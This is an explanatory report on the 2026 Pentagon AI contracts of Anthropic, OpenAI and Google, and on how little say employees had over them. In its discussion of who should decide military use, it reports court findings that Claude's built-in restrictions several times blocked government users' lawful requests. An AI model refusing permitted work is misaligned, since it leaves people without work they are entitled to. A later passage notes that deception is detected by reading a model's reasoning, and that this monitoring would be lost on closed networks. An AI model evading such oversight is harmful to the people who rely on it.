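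Anthropic lost the other case on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold its designation as a supply chain risk under a 2018 law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's support for regulating AI. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. The ruling meanwhile leaves the label in place, which bars the military and its contractors from using Claude.

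### OpenAI from Thursday evening to Friday night

OpenAI's staff had seen their company move towards military work for two years. It dropped its ban on military uses in January 2024, and that December it announced a partnership with Anduril, a defence technology company, on systems for stopping hostile drones. Early in 2026 it joined a team led by Applied Intuition in the drone-swarm contest that Google also entered. On 13 February, Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was talking to OpenAI, Google and xAI about using their models on classified systems. An employee who followed the news therefore knew about the talks two weeks before the deal, but not how far they had progressed.

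On Thursday 26 February, employees of OpenAI and Google signed an open letter that backed Anthropic and urged their own executives to resist pressure from the Pentagon. Neither company's chief executive signed, according to Invezz's *Anthropic-Pentagon standoff unites industry, exposes AI’s new fault lines* (2026).

That evening Altman sent staff a memo, which Axios obtained and reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI had long believed AI should not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons, and that it would try to reach a deal for classified work that excluded uses that were illegal or "unsuited to cloud deployments". He said leaders had been meeting about it for a couple of days and would meet the safety teams on Friday "before we decide what to do". Altman promised an all-hands meeting and office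 hours "as soon as we can", but did not commit to holding them before the decision. Newser's *OpenAI Chief Jumps Into Pentagon-Anthropic AI Fray*, summarising the Wall Street Journal, reported that there was no agreement yet and the talks could still collapse.

On Friday morning Altman told CNBC that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines. OPB's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026) quotes him adding, "I'm not sure where this is going to go."

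Trump posted his order against Anthropic at 3:47 pm Washington time, and OpenAI held an all-hands meeting just afterwards. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026), which relies on a person who attended and a written summary, reports that Altman told staff a potential agreement was emerging. He said that the government was willing to put OpenAI's red lines in the contract and would not force the company to make a model do a task the model had refused. OpenAI would choose which models to supply and would run them only in the cloud, not on "edge" systems, a category that can include drones and aircraft. Leaders also told staff that the hardest issue had been the possible use of the models for surveillance abroad.

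Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation at about 5 pm Washington time. Goldman's story is timestamped 5:43 pm, so the public could read about OpenAI's meeting almost as soon as it ended. A few hours later, Altman announced on X that OpenAI had reached an agreement with the Pentagon.

While most Google employees waited five months to hear about Maven, OpenAI's staff heard about the deal before the public announcement. It is less certain whether they heard before the company committed to it, because OpenAI has not said exactly when the two sides settled the terms. At best, staff had a few hours to object. There is no public record of what the safety teams advised on Friday, or whether their advice changed anything.

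A meeting also gives staff only the leaders' description of a contract. In Thursday's memo, Altman opposed autonomous lethal weapons. In Friday night's post, he wrote that the agreement required "human responsibility for the use of force", including for autonomous weapons. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026) noted that this did not go as far as Anthropic's ban and closely resembled existing Pentagon policy on "appropriate levels of human judgment". On Saturday, OpenAI said the contract ruled out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. An employee who had supported the deal on Friday afternoon because of the promised red lines could not check which description was closest to the contract's text.

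Altman defended the speed by saying that OpenAI had been trying to calm the dispute and avoid a much worse outcome. He also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. If those terms could have rescued Anthropic, a week of discussion with staff might have wasted the chance. But the Friday deadline applied to Anthropic, and neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon has pointed to one for OpenAI.

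### What changed after the deal

By Tuesday morning Altman was telling staff that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, Fortune, 2026) and *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’* (ABC News, via The Pulse of NH, 2026) describe the new terms. Altman said the new terms would come "in addition to everything else", so the original terms stayed.

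| Subject | As announced on 27 and 28 February | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass domestic surveillance | Also no intentional domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", consistent with the Fourth Amendment and two named statutes |
| Personal data bought from companies, such as phone locations | No explicit term | Surveillance using such data explicitly barred |
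| Military intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency | No announced exclusion | Excluded unless OpenAI makes a new agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | Human responsibility for the use of force; no directing of autonomous weapons | No change |
| Where the models run | Cloud only | No change |

The term on bought data probably mattered most. An agency that buys phone location records may be able to track people without a warrant. Nolan describes the practice as a legal grey area, so a promise to obey the law might not have prevented it. Excluding the intelligence agencies is easier to check than a rule about how they may use a model. The word "intentionally" weakens the general ban on surveillance, because it leaves room for the military to collect information about Americans while looking for something else. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called the wording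 on surveillance "a significant improvement" but pointed out that it did not address autonomous weapons.

Staff probably contributed to these changes, but it is hard to say how much. Many had signed the letter supporting Anthropic. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist at OpenAI, questioned in a public post whether the deal had been worth making, and Nolan reported that almost half a million people viewed the post. Altman explained the amendment in a memo to staff, which suggests he thought they needed persuading.

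But outsiders were raising the same objections as OpenAI's staff at the same time. Lawyers questioned the contract, and enough people downloaded Claude to put it at the top of Apple's App Store chart for the first time. Altman's regret that the deal had "looked" opportunistic could have been meant for customers as easily as for employees. The new term on purchased data resembled one that Anthropic had reportedly sought in its own talks, so it need not have come from OpenAI's staff.

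OpenAI could easily amend the deal after announcing it, because the Pentagon had already said that it did not want to conduct mass surveillance of Americans and needed a replacement for Claude within six months. Leaving the deal would have been riskier, because the government had just shown what it might do to a company that refused its terms. Staff had influence over the details of the contract when they probably had little chance of stopping it.

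Some staff and outside analysts also wanted independent lawyers to read the full contract and share their analysis with concerned employees. OpenAI could have arranged this before signing, and it would have dealt with the conflicting descriptions of the contract without circulating the text to the whole company.

### "You don't get to weigh in on that"

The United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran less than a day after Altman announced the deal. OpenAI held another all-hands meeting on Tuesday 3 March. The Pulse of NH, citing a person familiar with the meeting, reported that Altman told employees OpenAI does not "get to make operational decisions". He said they might approve of the attack on Iran and disapprove of the one on Venezuela, but "You don't get to weigh in on that."

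Altman was talking about individual military operations, and Anthropic's leaders publicly agreed with him on that subject. But few of the critics had made demands about individual operations. The open letter, McLaughlin's post and the request for independent lawyers were all about what OpenAI should agree to sell and on what terms. OpenAI could clearly decide those terms, since it had just reopened them.

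Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, resigned in March. She accepted that AI has an important role in national security, but thought OpenAI had announced the agreement before defining its limits well enough. In a post quoted in Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026), she wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". She expressed "deep respect" for Altman and the team.

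OpenAI replied that the agreement made its red lines clear and that it would keep discussing the issues with employees and others. With this reply, OpenAI defended the terms but did not address Kalinowski's complaint about the order of events. Altman had largely conceded that complaint when he said OpenAI should not have rushed. In Hirschman's terms, Kalinowski chose exit because there was too little time for voice. One resignation does not show how many colleagues felt the same, but hers is useful evidence because she objected to how the decision was made rather than to all military work.

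### What Anthropic's staff knew

Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December to 4 March. There is no public record of Anthropic staff seeing the drafts or helping to choose the two restrictions. Staff could follow the dispute from January through press reports and Amodei's public writing, as anyone else could. Many people in Silicon Valley praised Anthropic's refusal, and its staff may well have agreed with it, but that does not show that Amodei consulted them.

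Axios reported in February, citing one source, that there was "internal disquiet" among Anthropic's engineers about working with the Pentagon at all. An engineer with that view might have welcomed the refusal but still objected to the contract of up to $200 million that Anthropic had signed the previous summer.

The best-documented message to staff came after the decision. On 27 February, hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties, Amodei sent a 1,600-word memo to more than 2,000 employees, The Decoder reported. He called OpenAI's agreement "safety theater" and blamed Anthropic's treatment partly on its failure to support Trump. The Information published the memo on 4 March, and the government later cited it in court as evidence of hostility. The district court gave it little weight because there was no evidence that officials knew of it when they made the designation. Still, a chief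 executive who saw the memo published and used in court would have good reason to write less frankly to staff.

**Classified use through Palantir.** Anthropic announced in November 2024 that American defence and intelligence agencies would be able to use Claude through Palantir, on Amazon's servers. Staff could then know about the deployment, but there is no public record of whether Anthropic told or consulted them before signing. They would have found it harder to follow how the permitted uses grew. In 2024 Anthropic published exceptions to its usage policy that allowed foreign intelligence analysis but kept its ban on malicious cyber operations. By January 2026 the policy for the Pentagon's suppliers permitted offensive cyber operations, according to the district court. It is not publicly known when most employees learned of that change.

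Anthropic's leaders could not have told staff much about how the Pentagon was actually using Claude. The Pentagon uses Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. Anthropic cannot see the prompts that military users type or the risk scores that the software gives them. Its two restrictions were promises in a contract, and it had no technical means of enforcing them.

**The Venezuela operation.** In early January 2026 American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's leader. Axios, citing two sources, reported on 13 February that the military had used Claude during the operation itself, but it could not establish what for. *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that Claude appeared on the screens of officials monitoring the raid but played no meaningful part in it. Anthropic would not say publicly whether anyone had used Claude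 in any particular operation. There is no public record of what it told its staff, and many of them probably learned of the reported use from the press, about six weeks after the raid.

An Anthropic employee seems to have asked a counterpart at Palantir after the Maduro raid how the military had used Claude, according to SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Albergotti reported that the subject came up at a regular check-in between the companies, and that a Palantir executive took it as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic called this account false and said it had held only routine technical discussions with its partners.

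Michael later listed the question among his reasons for treating Anthropic as a risk. The district court could not tell from the government's records whether it had concerned ethics, law or Claude's performance, and nobody disputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to the use. If a single question to a partner can damage a company's relations with the military, leaders have a strong reason not to ask, and then they have nothing to pass on to staff. At OpenAI, leaders knew the terms and staff did not, but everyone at Anthropic may have been equally uninformed about what the customer knew.

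**The drone-swarm proposal.** While Amodei was negotiating over autonomous weapons, Anthropic made its own unsuccessful bid in the drone-swarm contest. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) made the proposal public on 2 March, after the talks had broken down. The proposal did not necessarily contradict Anthropic's position, since a commander who gives spoken orders may still be deciding whether to strike. But an employee proud of the company's stand on autonomous weapons would have wanted to know about the proposal and to ask who would control the drones after launch. There is no public record of whether staff knew about it before Bloomberg's story, or of any internal review.

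Anthropic may have discussed all three matters with its staff without anyone leaking it. OpenAI's meetings are better known mainly because attendees talked to reporters. The available evidence therefore does not show which company was more open with its employees.

### Who should decide on military use

Trump, Hegseth and Altman argued in 2026 that elected governments should make decisions about military force. Altman wrote to staff that a private company cannot outrank an elected government, according to Newser. Voters cannot remove a software company's chief executive or engineers, as they can a president. The appeals court took a similar view of the national security risks, writing that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance them.

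The practical concern, military planners told Albergotti, is that they might build a system around a supplier's model and then lose the use of it in the middle of an operation. Albergotti compared Anthropic to a fighter jet maker, which may warn that the plane becomes unreliable above a certain force but does not ask for a guarantee that no pilot will exceed it. The concern has some basis, since the appeals court noted, according to Stanciuc, that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The district court found that one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, arose because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix it. The court also found that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it.

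Staff who want to be consulted can accept most of this argument. They are asking for a say in what their company sells, which the company has to decide anyway, not a vote on whether to strike Iran. If a supplier declines a contract, the government can look for another, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to one. If the government cannot do without the product, Congress has already given it legal means to override a company's refusal, including the Defense Production Act.

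This reply is less convincing when there are few suppliers. In February 2026 Claude was the only model on the military's most sensitive systems, and an official admitted to Axios that competitors were "just behind" in specialised government uses. The open letter was also an attempt to get OpenAI and Google to hold the same position as Anthropic. If every leading company refused the same use, together they would have something close to a veto, at least until the government used its powers of compulsion or built its own model.

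Michael said that Anthropic had gone further than limiting what it sold. According to his declaration, its leaders had proposed in December that the Pentagon call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the red lines. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any other role in operational decisions. Even so, officials had good reason to resist the proposal, because a supplier that grants or refuses permission during an operation comes much closer to exercising military authority than one that agrees to fixed limits in advance.

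None of this settles what leaders should tell their staff before signing. Hegseth complained about "unelected tech executives", a group that includes Altman, who negotiated OpenAI's terms with the Pentagon. Any argument that engineers shouldn't comment on a military contract because they are unelected would also apply to him.

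## Google's classified Gemini agreement, April 2026

On 27 April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini, its main family of AI models, for classified work. Google never announced the agreement internally, and employees learned of it from news stories shared in group chats. The press had reported more than two months earlier that Google was discussing such a deal, but employees could not find out how far the talks had got. OpenAI's chief executive gave staff about a day's notice of that company's similar deal with the Pentagon.

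### What DeepMind had promised

Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds Gemini, had made stronger promises about military work than the rest of the company. Its co-founder and chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has said that the terms of Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind ruled out using the lab's technology for "military or intelligence purposes". That condition might explain why DeepMind never replied when the Pentagon approached it about Maven in 2017. In 2018 DeepMind publicly pledged not to take part in or support the making, trading or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Hassabis and Jeff Dean, who by 2026 was Google's chief scientist and one of the leaders of the Gemini project, also signed the pledge personally. Turner, the research scientist who lobbied against the Pentagon deal, thinks that Google has broken the acquisition terms and appears to have broken the pledge.

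Staff could do little to enforce either promise. The sale condition was part of an agreement between Google and DeepMind's owners, and it is unclear whether it still bound anyone twelve years later. The pledge depended on the people who had signed it. Google had also dropped the ban on weapons work from its AI Principles in 2025, so employees could no longer cite a company rule that the deal would break.

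### Two months of talks

Axios reported on 13 February that the Pentagon was talking to Google about using its models on classified systems, and within two weeks other reports said a deal was close. On 26 February, the day before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic, Turner posted about those reports in a DeepMind discussion channel. He says more than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. He understood that Google discouraged organising in its large channels, so he noted who had reacted and wrote to them privately about a petition. Maven's opponents, by contrast, had been able to find one another on open message boards.

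The petition asked Dean to "do everything in your power to stop any deal" that crossed its red lines, according to Firstpost's *Amid Anthropic–Pentagon clash, Google employees urges company to steer clear*. Those lines were the surveillance of American citizens and autonomous weapons without human oversight. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance* gives the New York Times figure of more than 100 signatures, while Turner, who wrote the petition, says about 250 people signed within a day or two. The newspaper may have used an early count. A separate public letter criticising the Pentagon's negotiating tactics had 175 Google signatures at first.

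Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* cites a DeepMind researcher who said senior managers had repeatedly insisted Google would not give in to the Pentagon and had urged employees to trust their leaders. Turner heard the same thing throughout March. He circulated a memo explaining why he expected Google to sign, but says it persuaded none of the senior people he was trying to reach. Transformer did not name its researcher, who may have been Turner, so the two accounts may not be independent.

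The managers may have believed their own assurances. Google's public sector business answered press questions when the contract became public, and DeepMind's managers may have known little more about the negotiations than their staff did. Maven also came through the sales side in 2017. But the assurances could have hurt the campaign more than silence would have, because an employee who believes a deal won't happen has no reason to organise against it in March.

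There were public signs that Google was moving closer to the Pentagon. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic feud could help Google* (2026) reported that month that Google was about to give the Pentagon's three-million-person workforce AI agents for unclassified work. An employee could still reasonably have thought that Google would accept only unclassified work.

### The letter and the signature

In April the press reported that Google was close to agreeing terms for classified work without the formal safeguards that Anthropic had demanded. On 27 April staff sent Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, a letter asking him to refuse all classified work. They wrote that harmful uses might otherwise occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them", according to The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026). This was a bigger demand than the February petition's.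 The signatories reasoned that a ban on particular uses achieves little if the company can't see whether the customer is complying. Turner signed, although he thought a ban on all classified contracts was the wrong limit to set.

The Irish Times reported more than 560 signatures, and AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported more than 600. A week later a DeepMind researcher put the total at about 1,000. People kept signing, which probably explains some of the difference. About two-fifths of the early signatories worked in the AI division and a similar share in the cloud division. At least 18 were senior staff, including directors and vice-presidents. One organiser, who may have had reason to overstate support, claimed "almost total consensus" against the work within DeepMind.

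Reports differ on whether Google signed the agreement on the day of the letter or the day after. Tech Newsday's *Google signs Pentagon AI deal despite internal employee opposition* (2026) puts the agreement a day after the letter, but The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* puts both on Monday. The later date probably comes from The Information, a technology news site, which first reported the deal on Tuesday.

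It is less certain whether Google signed the deal before or after Bloomberg reported the staff letter on Monday. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) appeared at 4:10 pm UTC, which was 12:10 pm in Washington and 9:10 am in California. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) cites a person familiar with the deal who said that Google signed it at 4 pm on Monday, but it does not give a time zone. Google signed about four hours after the story about the letter if the source meant Washington time, about seven hours after it if the source meant California time, and about an hour before it if the source meant London time. An American time is more likely because the contract is between an American company and the Pentagon.

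In either case the letter had little chance of changing the contract. The signatories expressed concern about "ongoing negotiations", but a contract that is ready to sign on Monday afternoon has usually already gone through internal approval. Staff knew that the deal existed but not what stage it had reached, so they could not tell how long they had to organise.

### A note in a newsletter

The closest thing to an announcement was a note by Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, in the middle of a routine internal newsletter that Monday. Transformer reported that Walker wrote that Google strongly supported the consensus in the field "regarding lawful use of AI", but he did not mention a deal. Andreas Kirsch, then a research scientist at DeepMind, said he woke up to a "worst-case version" of what employees had feared, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*.

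Google then told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the American military and would continue to. A DeepMind researcher told Fortune's Beatrice Nolan that the memo did not explicitly acknowledge the agreement. The researcher said that, a week after the signing, many colleagues still did not know about the agreement, and some had not heard of the letter against it.

Classification can't explain why Google's leaders did not clearly tell employees about the agreement. On Tuesday a Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had amended its contract with the Pentagon, so Google was free to disclose that the agreement existed, at least by then. Before the signing, leaders had an ordinary commercial reason to say nothing about the talks.

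### Turner's attempts to reach the leadership

Turner has described in detail what happened when he took his objections to the people in charge. He is the only source for most of these private exchanges, and the others involved might describe them differently.

Turner began his campaign in January, after Department of Homeland Security officers had killed at least two people. At first he wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to the agencies involved. He wrote to Dean, who suggested that he email Pichai, Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. None of them replied, so Turner asked Dean to lunch, and Dean agreed to meet a few weeks later. Before they met on 17 March, the Pentagon gave Anthropic its ultimatum over "all lawful use", and Turner began trying to stop a similar deal at Google.

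Turner hoped Dean would threaten Pichai with his resignation if Google signed. Few employees had as much influence as Dean, who was the company's thirtieth employee and a leader of its most important AI project. Turner has not revealed what Dean said at lunch, but guesses that he never made the threat, because he thinks it would have led to at least some binding limits in the contract. The lack of such limits is weak evidence of what Dean said, since he could have threatened to leave and failed to persuade Pichai, or pressed him more mildly without changing the contract.

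On 1 April Turner sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal for contract terms and a body to review such deals. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. At first neither replied, and then one referred him to more junior colleagues. The juniors gave the proposal an initial review and seemed to like it, but said he would not get an answer for months. Turner warned the senior staff that there might not be that much time, since the Pentagon wanted "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts by early July. He asked them to decide whether Hassabis should look at the proposal again. The senior staff did not reply, and Google signed the agreement 26 days after Turner sent Hassabis the proposal.

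Turner accepts that there may have been a legitimate complication he didn't know about. For example, policy staff who knew the contract was nearly finished could hardly have said so to a colleague who was campaigning against it. But nobody had to answer him by a set date, so his proposal could go unread until it was too late to matter. He had unusually good access for a research scientist, including a lunch with the chief scientist and a reply from the chief executive of DeepMind, but he still didn't know that Google was about to sign.

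### What Google agreed to

The agreement lets the Pentagon use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". The Decoder reported that Google described it as an extension of a contract from the previous November. Since the Pentagon was already a customer, there may have been no separate bid for staff to notice.

The contract covers the two uses that most worried staff. Under it, Google's models are not meant to be used, and "should not be used", for mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight and control". Transformer reported that Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, wrote on X that "should not" does not create an enforceable obligation, whereas "shall not" or "will not" would. If the Pentagon used Gemini to build profiles of Americans from legally bought data, Google could complain that this went against the stated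 intention, but on Bullock's reading it could not claim a breach of contract.

The phrase "appropriate human oversight" is also loose. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, pointed out that it doesn't necessarily require a person to intervene between the identification of a target and the order to fire.

Another clause states that the agreement gives Google no right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly accepted something close to this, since neither claimed a right to decide on individual military operations. The clause matters more in a contract without binding limits on use, because Google then has no agreed rule to cite when it objects to a lawful operation.

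Google also agreed that, if the government asks, it will adjust the safety settings and filters that make Gemini refuse certain requests. Bullock reads the clause as obliging Google to remove any safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful. OpenAI says it kept "full discretion" over its own safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). An OpenAI employee who distrusted the contract therefore had more reason than a Google employee to hope that the model would refuse some uses. Bullock told Nolan that Google's terms looked more permissive than OpenAI's, but warned that OpenAI had published a smaller part of its contract and that other clauses might undermine its assurances.

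Google may not be able to tell how the Pentagon uses Gemini. Turner says managers reassured staff that the Pentagon would get only "API access", meaning that its software would send requests to the model and receive answers. An ordinary customer's requests go to Google's servers, where Google can check them. Turner thinks the military's requests will instead go to servers inside the government's secure network, which send nothing back to Google. This is his guess, but the signatories of the April letter also warn that Google cannot monitor its models on classified networks cut off from the outside, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.

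Turner is also concerned about the safety of the models themselves. Developers look for signs that a model is deceiving its users by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Google's specialists could not do this on a closed military network, so the military would have to train specialists of its own.

### The Pentagon's hesitation

Staff pressure had some effect, mainly on the customer. In March Anthropic sued the government for designating it a supply chain risk, and AI researchers from competing companies, including Dean, signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner says he encouraged Dean to sign and recruited 8 of the 18 signatories from DeepMind.

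On 18 March the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google. The paper's sources said the officials remembered that Google had dropped Maven after staff protests almost eight years earlier, and a former official said the brief had added to their concerns. Some people in the administration feared that Google might agree to broad military use of its AI and then back out again.

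How much the brief added is harder to judge, because that part of the story depends on one unnamed former official. Any delay it caused was short, since Google signed less than six weeks after the report. The officials' worry may also have made the terms worse from the staff's point of view. A customer who expects a supplier's employees to revolt has good reason to demand a contract that gives the supplier no veto and requires it to adjust its filters. But the dispute with Anthropic could also have led the Pentagon to ask for those terms, and no published account of the negotiations establishes why they were included.

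The Pentagon's hesitation also gave Google's leaders a reason not to tell staff how the talks were going. An open argument inside the company in April might have confirmed the Pentagon's fears just as Google was trying to close the deal.

### Google's defence of the deal

Google's spokesperson said the company still shared the field's opposition to using AI for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, The Decoder reported. Google could also argue that it was doing what most of its competitors had done. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, Nolan reported, and Anthropic's treatment showed what might happen to a company that refused.

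Hassabis had defended the removal of the weapons and surveillance pledges in 2025. He argued that the world had changed since Google bought DeepMind, that several companies now offered advanced models, and that American technology companies had a duty to help defend their country. He also said in an interview after the change that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner pointed out the contradiction in an internal channel, where many colleagues said they were disappointed.

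Hassabis's remark can be read charitably, since Google still weighs benefits against risks, as it did in 2018. But staff had relied on the explicit bans, and Google can hardly weigh the harms of a deal when the customer may use the model for any lawful purpose and doesn't have to tell Google how it used it.

The 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons raises a similar problem. Dean and Hassabis could argue that selling a general-purpose model is not the same as supporting such weapons. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan said current language models are too slow and too large to run on something like a drone, and was more worried about the precedent for later systems. Turner replies that a seller is still responsible even if it doesn't know what a customer does with a model. He thinks people who signed the pledge should explain why staying at Google is consistent with it, say they no longer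 hold to it, or leave.

### The resignations

Turner left on 9 June without another job. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported that René Mayrhofer, a Google director who worked on Android security, announced his resignation the same month and called the decision "unavoidable". That summer Turner knew of nobody else who had left over the deal. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that by early August several employees had publicly given the deal as their reason for resigning. Kirsch resigned in October, criticising the company's oversight of its military work.

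Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer in London who worked on making electricity grids more efficient, stopped work the day after the agreement became public. She used up her sick leave and holiday, then formally resigned on 20 October, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel, had troubled her for much longer. In 2025 she asked to discuss it at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. She also posted links to news articles in internal channels, but said that any containing the word "genocide" disappeared under a rule against "aggressive language". In *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), Liguori said she saw value in fighting from the inside, but the mental toll had become too great.

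Like other Google employees, Liguori had signed an agreement never to disparage the company, even after leaving, but she spoke to journalists anyway. In early November a Google executive told staff in Britain that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after they left. Breese credits Liguori with helping to bring this about. The concession, one of the few that staff won after April, makes it safer for former employees in Britain to speak, but it gives current employees no information about the next contract.

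Dean's departure is harder to interpret. On 5 August Google announced that he was leaving after 27 years to start a company with Sanjay Ghemawat, another senior engineer. Pichai said they were leaving on good terms and that Google would invest in their company, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026). Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive the same day and became its chairman.

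Turner welcomed Dean's exit as honouring the 2018 pledge, but acknowledged that no public information linked it to the Pentagon deal. Google had other troubles that summer. Axios reported that its Gemini 3.5 Pro model was months late and that several leading researchers had gone to competitors. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, described an exhausted workforce. An investment from Google would also be unusual after a resignation in protest. Dean may have had several reasons, but he left more than three months after the signing, too late for the threat of his departure to affect the contract.

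### Why staff had less leverage than in 2018

The letter against Maven eventually had nearly 5,000 signatures, about five times as many as the 2026 letter had in early May. Laura Nolan, the engineer who resigned over Maven, gave Fortune several reasons why staff now have less influence. Layoffs and cost-cutting have made technology workers less secure, and she said companies want to spend the money on AI that they think may replace engineers. When staff were in a stronger position, they were paid and treated well enough that they never felt much need to organise. Google had also closed many of the internal forums where the Maven protest spread. The DeepMind researcher agreed that automation was making it harder to resist.

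These reasons fit ordinary software engineers better than leading AI researchers, whom Google was struggling to keep. Turner had assumed from the start that Pichai would not care if 100 research engineers left, but might listen to a few people who were very hard to replace. He thought Google could break up a larger group by offering some of its members big retention bonuses, which would make the rest doubt that anyone else would leave. He therefore decided to rely on Dean alone, though this had the weakness of making the whole plan depend on one person's decision.

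Google's leaders also had more to lose by giving in to staff than they did over Maven in 2018, and would have even if staff had been as angry and as well organised as they were then. In 2018 Google could satisfy them by letting an 18-month contract expire, which lost it future business and some goodwill at the Pentagon. In 2026 the government had just told its contractors to stop dealing with a company that refused its terms.

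Even the Maven protesters influenced only the renewal of Google's contract. Opponents of the Gemini agreement could also try to influence its renewal, but they would first need to know when the amended contract ends.

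## What company safety frameworks promise staff, and one proposed alternative

Google's published procedures did not entitle its staff to be told about the Gemini agreement before the company signed it. In their safety frameworks, AI developers have made more specific promises about who is told what. These frameworks are published policies for testing models for dangerous capabilities and deciding whether to deploy them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own frameworks.

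The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has separate clauses on what employees may read and how they can report a breach. Under them, an Anthropic engineer can expect to read an analysis of whether Claude could help someone make a biological weapon, but has no right to be told when the company is negotiating with an army.

### Who decides at Anthropic

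The policy covers catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic's specialists assess these risks in a Risk Report, ask colleagues to criticise the draft, and usually consult outside experts. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether deployment plans can go ahead. Afterwards they send their decision, the report and the colleagues' criticism to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors.

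This is a form of consultation, since leaders hear from some staff before they approve the report. But Anthropic does not specify which employees it must ask, and it asks them about gaps in the risk analysis, not about whether to serve a particular customer. Anthropic's directors also receive the criticism, which is an improvement on OpenAI in 2023, when directors depended on executives' own accounts. However, they normally receive it after the decision. The directors and the trust must approve a report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that competitors already create.

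The reports also come too late to give most staff influence over a release. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, and each covers models deployed by a date up to 30 days earlier. If a report published on 31 March covers models deployed by 1 March, a model released on 2 March might not appear in a Risk Report until the end of September. Anthropic has to publish a separate analysis sooner if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, but it can publish that analysis on launch day.

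### What staff may read

The April version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* promised to share "final, unredacted Risk Reports" with staff who have regular clearance, the ordinary level of access inside the company. The July version promises the unredacted report only to "a large number of Anthropic employees (at least 200)" and a "minimally-redacted" copy to everyone else with regular clearance. Anthropic had more than 2,000 employees in February, so the guaranteed 200 are less than a tenth of them.

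Anthropic explained that some information matters to the risk assessment but is too sensitive to circulate throughout a growing company, which is a fair reason for a developer worried about spies and thieves. It is less clear who chooses the 200. The choice matters because Anthropic relies on them to raise concerns if the public version leaves out something that an outside safety researcher would need. They can't order a remedy. Anthropic must commission an external review if the trust asks for one. Otherwise, a review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that could largely automate AI research and the officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust judges the redactions significant.

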